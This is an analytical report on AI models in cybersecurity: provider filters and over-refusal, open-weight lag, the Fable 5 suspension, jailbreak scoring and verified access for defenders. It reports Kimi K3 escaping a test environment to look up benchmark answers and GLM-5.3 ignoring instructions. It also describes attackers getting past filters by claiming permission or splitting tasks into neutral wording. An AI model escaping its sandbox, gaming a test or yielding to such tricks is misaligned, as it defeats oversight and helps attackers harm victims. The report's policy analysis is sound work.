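Axios found that the hackers in the study mostly used closed models, which is odd if switching is this effective. Part of the explanation may be that Cisco Talos looked for logs left by coding assistants, and an attacker who runs a model some other way might leave none. Talos doesn't report how many models were closed or open. The name of the coding assistant doesn't show which model it was running either, since Moonshot ran most of its own tests of Kimi inside Claude Code.

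If most of these attackers did use hosted models, they may have had no reason to switch to unrestricted ones, since claiming to have permission was usually enough to get help. Cisco Talos also describes Hephaestus, an attack framework whose operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Hephaestus split the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and described their tasks in neutral words, and the logs contain little or no sign of a model objecting. If it ran on hosted models, an uncensored one would have helped its operators very little.

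Some attackers probably also lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves. The Chinese-speaking operator who watched the surveillance cameras tried to use hosted AI models without enough credit to pay for them, and is unlikely to buy ten data-centre chips. The bulk mailer left nearly all the technical work to his assistant, with instructions as short as "u do it", and would have struggled to set up a large model alone.

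The effect of stricter filters depends on which explanation is right. Attackers who stay because hosted models are easy to fool would move to open-weight models once that changed, and the provider could no longer see what they were doing. Attackers who stay because they can't run a large model would have to accept a smaller one, pay for a foreign service or give up. David Bianco, writing for Cisco Talos, says that state-backed hackers moved to models on their own machines after being banned by providers, but he cites no evidence. Researchers could test the explanations by comparing which models each attacker used in the months before and after a provider tightened its filters.

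### The training material that Moonshot removed

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot tried to restrict the model without relying on refusals, by removing cyberattack material from its training to make it less able to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploits during training, although nobody was deliberately teaching it to hack. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

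Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
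| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. CAISI had already found the predecessor better at exploits than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June.

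The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker could make up some of this by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, these scores would mean that the model's chance of success on a single attempt fell from about 54% to 42%, and five attempts with the released model would succeed more often than three with the other. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may now be unable to do some of them at all, so retries would help less than this.

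Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a trained refusal. Removing the refusals from K3.1 Pro wouldn't teach it what Moonshot left out. An attacker would have to train it for hacking, which takes suitable material and more skill. Saxe expects some attackers to do this. But the model still has most of its hacking ability, because that ability comes with being good at programming. To remove much more of it, Moonshot would probably have to make the model a worse programmer, which few users would accept.

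The removal also affects everyone in the same way. Anthropic can give a verified penetration tester a less restricted model, but a hospital that downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same weights as a criminal. The hospital avoids false refusals, but the answers it gets on this kind of task are somewhat more likely to be wrong, and it gets no notice that another model might do better.

Moonshot could achieve only so much alone, because an attacker who cares about the last few points can download DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash instead. Still, Moonshot's model would have beaten V4.1 Flash without the removal, and the released version does not. That fits Moonshot's stated aim, which Maier describes as keeping open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

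### What holds defenders back

Defenders can download everything in that table too, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. The research group Epoch AI used the model to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Firefox's developers could run the same search and fix the flaw, while an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

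In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) uses this example to argue that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. He thinks open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. A few weeks earlier, he had written that little seemed to have changed since the release of GLM-5.3's weights. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. A quiet first month was not strong evidence that little had changed, because attackers need time to adopt a model and victims may not notice a break-in for weeks.

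Defenders can benefit from unrestricted models only if they are able to run them. Attackers face the same hardware prices but fewer rules. An attacker who steals the keys to a company's cloud account, as the operator behind the React2Shell tool tried to do, could rent computers at the victim's expense. A hospital has to pay for computing from its own budget and have someone on staff who knows how to run the model.

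A company also needs permission to use an open-weight model. Its lawyers have to read the licence before anyone uses the model at work, while criminals can ignore the terms. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a separate licence for the newer model.

Some defenders may not use Chinese models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government systems in February 2025. Running a model locally addresses one concern behind such rules, that data will end up in China, but not the concern that the model itself may behave badly. A team that avoids Chinese models can use Google's Gemma 4, but the version Li and colleagues tested is much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 31 billion parameters compared to 2.8 trillion.

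The concerns about these models' behaviour are practical as well as political. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. An attacker may not care if an agent breaks something on a victim's server, but a defender would be running the agent on its own network, perhaps with access to its passwords. The defender would also have to build the monitoring that a hosted provider might otherwise supply.

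Timing also favours the attacker. An attacker can spend a month setting up a model and strike when it works, but a defender who hasn't prepared has to start during the break-in. Downloading 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours over a one-gigabit connection, and more than a day over one a tenth as fast. The team then needs machines that can run the model. Bianco doubts that most organizations could switch models during an incident as Hugging Face did.

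### Bianco's four options

Bianco advises teams to first measure how often hosted models refuse their requests, then choose among four ways of running a model without a provider's filters. He describes the drawbacks of each but gives no prices.

The most direct way for a security team to use an unrestricted model is to run one on its own hardware. The team can then choose any model, and nobody can suddenly change the rules. Bianco warns of a high upfront cost, months of waiting for chips, and the need for specialists that most security teams don't employ.

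A team can rent hardware instead of buying it. Services such as Baseten, Together AI and Amazon Bedrock let customers bring their own model and don't add refusals. Suppose a server costs $400,000 to buy or $30 an hour to rent (both figures are invented, and leave out staff and electricity). Buying becomes cheaper after about 13,300 hours, or 18 months of continuous use. A team that needs the model for 200 hours a year would pay $6,000 a year in rent. But Bianco says that dedicated machines are often in short supply, and a team that rents only in an emergency may not find one that day. Shared machines are easier to get, but using them can bring back the filters and the concerns about who sees the data.

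With an automatic fallback, the team keeps using a hosted model for most work, and a program passes any refused request to a smaller model that the team controls. This needs less hardware, but the team has to maintain two systems and make sure that both models interpret a request in the same way. Bianco promises "a guaranteed response", but that response may be wrong. The smaller model gets the requests that the filter rated most suspicious, and these may include the hardest malware. The program also has to recognize a refusal, which is easy when the provider labels it and harder when the model gives a vague answer. Every request still goes to the hosted model first, so the provider receives the sensitive data and may count the refusals against the account.

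Bianco's last option, which he calls the most speculative, is a model that a whole industry pays for and governs. Many industries already have groups that share information about threats, and such a group could run a model tuned to the attacks its members face. The members would have to agree on who may use it and for what. They would also compete for it when an attack hit many of them at once. Suppose that 50 hospitals share enough computers to run five investigations at a time, and that each hospital is investigating something 2% of the time. If their incidents were unrelated, the system would be overloaded less than one time in a thousand. If the same ransomware hit 20 of them at the same time, 15 would have to wait.

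## Capabilities available only in the strongest models

Attackers can download models that do much of what providers block. For that work, the critics' fourth premise holds, because the downloadable models are about as good as the hosted ones. But the newest hosted models can do some things that no downloadable model can do yet. Blocking those abilities can protect people, but only until a downloadable model catches up, and only if defenders use that time.

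### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's first factor is capability gain, or how much more an attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with tools already available, such as scanners, public exploit collections, and fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. The gain is smaller if the model produces many answers and only some work, because the attacker needs the expertise to pick the good ones.

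Capability gain is one of four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, do the same |
| Breadth | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
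| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

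By this rule, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example is serious in December 2021 but gets level 0 today, although the model's output is the same. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, so the total could understate the severity of the 2021 case. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise the level for a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

The result depends heavily on which other tools are included in the comparison. Kimi K2.7 is a solid point of comparison because people have already downloaded it and nobody can withdraw it. Another company's hosted model is a weaker one because that company can still block the task. If Anthropic allows a task because OpenAI's model already does it, and OpenAI reasons the same way about Anthropic's model, each company can use the other to justify allowing something that both could block.

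None of the four axes measures what defenders lose when the provider closes the gap a jailbreak exposed. The scale can help a provider decide how urgently to respond, but the provider has to work out separately whether a new filter is worth its false refusals.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Friday night no customer could use either model.

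Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped alarm the Trump administration, which was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. On June 12 the government imposed export controls on both models. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's statement from that day, which said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

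The order covered citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States, including many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other officials had told the administration that the jailbreak was fairly simple and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things.

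Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, and said that Amazon's findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of the findings. She wrote that they involved prompts meant to support defensive work, and that nobody had used the model for mass exploitation.

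On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for about two and a half weeks.

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

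Anthropic had a stake in the result of its own tests because its most important product was off the market, and its announcement doesn't explain how it ran them. Confirming a flaw in lines of code that someone has pointed out is much easier for a model than finding the flaw in a whole program. The tests also covered only what Amazon had reported, and the same technique might have unlocked something more dangerous. Anthropic denies this in its account of the episode, writing that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

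Still, Anthropic's claim is fairly credible. Stamos and Moussouris both supported it, and anyone with Amazon's report could test Kimi K2.7 on the same code. The government's testing centre, CAISI, also examined the safeguards. In Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new versions were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement concerns how hard the safeguards are to defeat, not whether Kimi K2.7 could do the same work.

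Security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version of Mythos and that people bypassed its restriction within days. He was right about the bypass, and Anthropic expects people to find more. But his short post doesn't compare what the jailbroken model produced with what other models could do, so it can't show how much an attacker gained.

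If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension is a clear example of what the critics complain about. Attackers could get the same output from Kimi K2.7, while defenders lost two models and then got one back with a stricter filter. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more ordinary coding. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a critical commentary on the model's return, predicted that security companies would move to Chinese models, because even companies with special access couldn't build products on the restricted models. OpenAI relaxed its rule against building such products for some partners in August.

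### How far ahead the hosted models are

Researchers measure the lead by finding the best open-weight model and asking how long ago the best hosted models were at the same level.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The institute also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had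 no defenders trying to stop the attack.

The lead had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI did not predict how soon open-weight models would match these two models.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many cybersecurity tests into one index. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, therefore estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the strongest models in October. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the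 scores are based on only a few tests.

For AI in general, the lead is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten that model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

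| Measurement | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months in October |
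| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Fable 5.1 (September) | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

The difference between six to seven months and three months is probably smaller than it looks. A lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Lee and Barry counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 had come out in August. If they had counted from its release, as AISI does, the lag would be four to five months. Raschka's figure also includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out after Lee and Barry published their estimate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), another general estimate from Epoch AI, gives a longer lag than Raschka's.

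The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 general benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, so private tests may better measure how it handles unfamiliar work, such as an attacker's search for an unknown flaw.

The average lag can also hide large differences between tasks. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5. It built exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine nearly as often as Mythos Preview did. Yet it completed only three of the security company Irregular's thirteen multi-stage attacks, and AsiaOne reports that it still trails the leading models. A provider that set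 its filters by the average lag could block work that attackers can already do with other models, while allowing work that they can't yet do well without the provider's model.

Even the people who build the strongest models find it hard to predict how long those models will keep their lead. In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview but scored five points lower on Epoch AI's index, so how quickly it caught up depends on the test.

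The lower price of open-weight models can make up for some of their lag. One of AISI's long attack runs cost about $85 with either Opus model and about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", but only for defenders with access to the most capable closed models. A hospital with an ordinary account has Fable 5, whose filters block most of the abilities in question. When Fable 5's successors extend the lead over open-weight models, that does little for the hospital's own security work. The hospital benefits mainly when someone with better access finds flaws in the software it uses and the makers fix them.

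Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model publicly. According to Fasano and colleagues, the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI had 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws that the list doesn't yet show as fixed, and they probably started with the worst. But the backlog is so large that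 finding flaws faster would do little good by itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders start with 5,000 known flaws, fix 30 a month, and have six months before attackers get a similar model. At the end of that time, 4,820 flaws will remain. A twelve-month lead would leave 4,640, while fixing 300 a month for six months would leave 3,200. When defenders fix few flaws a month, extending their lead achieves very little, and a provider could help more by paying for engineers to write and test repairs.

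The formula treats every open flaw as equally dangerous, which overstates the problem. Attackers won't rediscover all of them, and many may be hard to exploit or in software that few people use. The formula also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

In open-source projects, developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this delay the patch gap. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model turned such fixes into a working attack for about $1,000 worth of computing, and did so for six recent releases.

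Once a fix is public, an attacker doesn't need a model good enough to find the flaw independently. A restricted model might find a flaw that GLM-5.3 never would, but GLM-5.3 may be able to exploit it within days of the fix's publication. For that flaw, the defenders' lead ends when the fix appears, even if the open-weight model is still months behind in general. Projects can respond by shipping security updates sooner or by publishing the code only when the update is ready. Neither restricting the strongest model nor giving more defenders access to it shortens the time between publishing a fix and shipping the update.

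People also have to handle these reports. Lambert describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026, including flaws in PHP and in GitLab, a service developers use to manage code. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. He sees that as the system working, since more people and money are going into repairs. But responders already at their limit can't do much with a tool that finds another thousand flaws, and one that writes reliable fixes might help them more.

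### Attackers who don't need the strongest model

Withholding rare abilities also protects people only from attackers who would use them, and many criminals succeed without them. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) because they can still break into systems through flaws that are years old. As of September, he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days and little evidence that attackers were routinely creating them with AI. He added that attackers would quickly adopt AI that could carry out a whole attack.

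Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that is fairly good at many tasks could change it more than one that is exceptionally good at finding flaws. With a private model, one criminal could manage several hacking agents as they break into networks and spread through them. If Saxe is right, GLM-5.2 already gave criminals most of what they needed, and restrictions on Mythos couldn't take it away.

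These arguments imply that restrictions on the strongest models have limited benefits, but also that they burden defenders less. A hospital threatened by criminals who use old flaws needs to install updates, check its settings and watch its logs. It can do all of this without Mythos if the filters on the models it has allow the work. Teams that face spies or defend widely used software lose more without Mythos, because their attackers look for unknown flaws.

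Some critics argue that the lead no longer matters. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote prematurely in June that freely available models had closed the gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3, released two months after Uren's article, strengthens his argument as it applies to exploit building.

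Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. The security company Aisle claimed that its AI agents beat Mythos in several tests, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. A skilled team with good tools may therefore get close to the strongest model's results with a weaker model. Skilled attackers can build such tools too, and defenders who build them need the strongest models less.

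### Holding back a whole model

A filter on a public model lets everyone use the capabilities the provider considers safe. If the provider doesn't trust its filters, it can withhold the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model that had reached only the lower "High" level on the company's scale, according to Axios. Those defenders got more help, but not with the abilities that had led OpenAI to delay Astra. By mid-October GPT-6 Astra was at the top of Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so outside researchers waited at most about two months to test it.

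Z.ai chose a shorter delay for GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it let selected security partners use the model for two weeks, then released the weights under a licence that places few limits on use. In two weeks, partners could scan some of their most important code but could repair little of it. OpenAI could extend its delay if the tests went badly, whereas Z.ai lost that option once people had downloaded the weights.

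On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause prevents strangers from jailbreaking a new model through an ordinary account, but it also withholds the model from programmers, doctors and everyone else who has no interest in hacking. With Fable 5, Anthropic had accepted many false refusals to avoid withholding the model from these users.

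A delayed model produces no false refusals for defenders outside the approved group, because they cannot send it requests. A hospital that might have used the model to find a security flaw cannot know what it missed. Complaints and refusal rates would therefore show no burden from the delay.

A delay also becomes less useful as open-weight models improve. Suppose a model with similar abilities will be available for download in six months, approved defenders have the hosted model throughout, and attackers would jailbreak it on the day of its public release. A two-month delay then gives defenders a two-month head start instead of none. If the hosted model's filters would have stopped the attackers anyway, the delay does not improve security. After the six months, continuing to withhold the hosted model would mainly affect people who don't want to run a model themselves.

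### The cryptographic findings

In December 2026 the dispute shifted from models to discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and shows who sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography and reported them to the US government, saying they posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

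Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The news had already prompted Raschka to calculate how far behind open-weight models were. He cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the public lead doesn't show how long a laboratory has had a discovery.

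An attacker who learns of a weakness that nobody else knows about gains a great deal, which is a good reason to keep the details secret. But the people who use the affected system need to know that they should replace it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

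Her objection is strongest when repairs take longer than the lead lasts. Suppose that replacing a weakened system takes 36 months and that attackers will discover the weakness in seven months. If the companies stay silent until then, users will be exposed for 36 months after attackers discover it. If the companies warn users today without explaining the attack, the replacement starts seven months sooner and the exposure lasts 29 months. Publishing the full attack today would expose users for 36 months, starting immediately.

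A warning is also risky, because attackers would learn which system to study and may find the weakness in three months instead of seven. Users would then be exposed for 33 months, still less than if the companies had said nothing, but the exposure would begin four months earlier. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they know how. If the weakness affects secrecy, replacing the system later won't protect those messages, so every month of silence adds to what attackers may eventually read.

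## Verified access for defenders

A filter can't distinguish a hospital's incident responder from a criminal by text alone, so with verified access the provider also checks the user's identity and work. Once the responder is approved, the provider loosens the restrictions on her account, while the criminal's account keeps the ordinary ones. If the checks work, approved defenders avoid much of the burden that critics describe, and attackers gain nothing.

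Many defenders need verified access, according to Anthropic. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use those models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but a team that analyses malware or tests exploits has good reason to apply.

### What an application involves

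Suppose the hospital applies for Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, and an owner or administrator of the organization's account must submit it. The applicant gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and applies from an email address at its domain, which links her to the hospital. She also shows a passport or another government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Finally, she describes what her team does and how it will use Claude.

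At this tier, she also has to attest to Anthropic that hospital staff sign in with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and that the hospital replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. On most of its products, an administrator then has to turn on access for specific people or projects.

After granting access, Anthropic monitors the account. By default it keeps the programme's data to look for misuse, and people may review conversations that its automatic systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance to get rid of the filters. With fewer filters, the provider depends more on noticing abuse after it has begun.

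OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. An organization fills in a form and proves to Persona, an identity-checking company, that it is a real business. OpenAI reviews whether the organization is eligible, and an administrator switches on the access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests testing the access by asking the model for a proof of concept, to run only on one's own machine, for the React2Shell flaw that an attacker in the Cisco Talos logs had used. An approved account may get the proof of concept. If the model offers a "defensive verifier" instead, the access may still be off.

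These checks establish more about the user than about the target. In-house red teams attack their own organization's systems to test them. Anthropic requires these teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model can't tell whether that happened before a particular request. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a new security model in November 2026, says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training helps prevent an agent from straying onto someone else's server, but it doesn't help if the user lies about the scope.

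### The programmes as they stand

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of large organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing on April 7 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The project began with about 50 participants and added 150 in June, including power, water and healthcare organizations (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them. Fable 5 came out a week after the expansion with safeguards that were strong but not precise.

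A separate programme gave vetted security teams looser restrictions on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic merged the two in October.

OpenAI began with a broader group. It announced Trusted Access before Glasswing and had extended it to thousands of individuals and organizations by May, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant to unlock | Models with looser restrictions |
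|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | The same |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same |
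| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Those models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

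Anthropic's and OpenAI's lowest tiers cover similar work but different models. Anthropic's includes its strongest models, with safeguards that depend on the tier, while OpenAI's mostly excludes its strongest models. A hospital with only Daybreak Blue gets OpenAI's standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may have to choose between the best model and one that can analyze the malware it finds.

Approved users still get some refusals. Anthropic warns that its filters will still block some permitted work. It also bans denial-of-service attacks in every tier, so even an approved team can't use Claude to test whether its own website would withstand one. OpenAI says its filters and models can still refuse approved users' requests.

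Glasswing has produced the most visible results. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count shows that partners used their access heavily, but not how many of these flaws they would have found in the same months with an ordinary model. When Anthropic (2026) launched another programme for defenders on October 8, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

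### What OpenAI's completion rates measure

OpenAI tested how often its models respond to advanced, attack-like requests, such as linking several exploits together, getting round a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
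| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference here, gaining the user one more answer per 200 requests. It removes the outer filters that screen security requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol has also learned to refuse many of these requests itself. OpenAI had to train a different model to answer those.

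One published example is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can let someone into the user's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, but the older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Blue. A red team might need such a tool to imitate a thief, but very few hospital responders would.

The test therefore shows little about routine defence. OpenAI recommends Blue for malware analysis and incident response, but its announcement gives no comparable rate for either.

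The percentages don't measure skill either, because OpenAI counted whether a model responded, not whether an attack worked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* nevertheless reported that Sol "succeeded" in 1.5% of the requests. The two models were much closer on tests of ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, while Sol with Blue access did best within the standard step limit in a harder test on Chrome's V8 engine.

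That second result is odd if Sol refuses almost all requests to develop exploits. Sol may respond differently to a contained exercise than to a bare request for an attack tool. If so, a Blue user who sets up a well-described test environment may get much more help than 2.0% suggests, though OpenAI didn't test this directly.

### Waiting, identity papers and stored data

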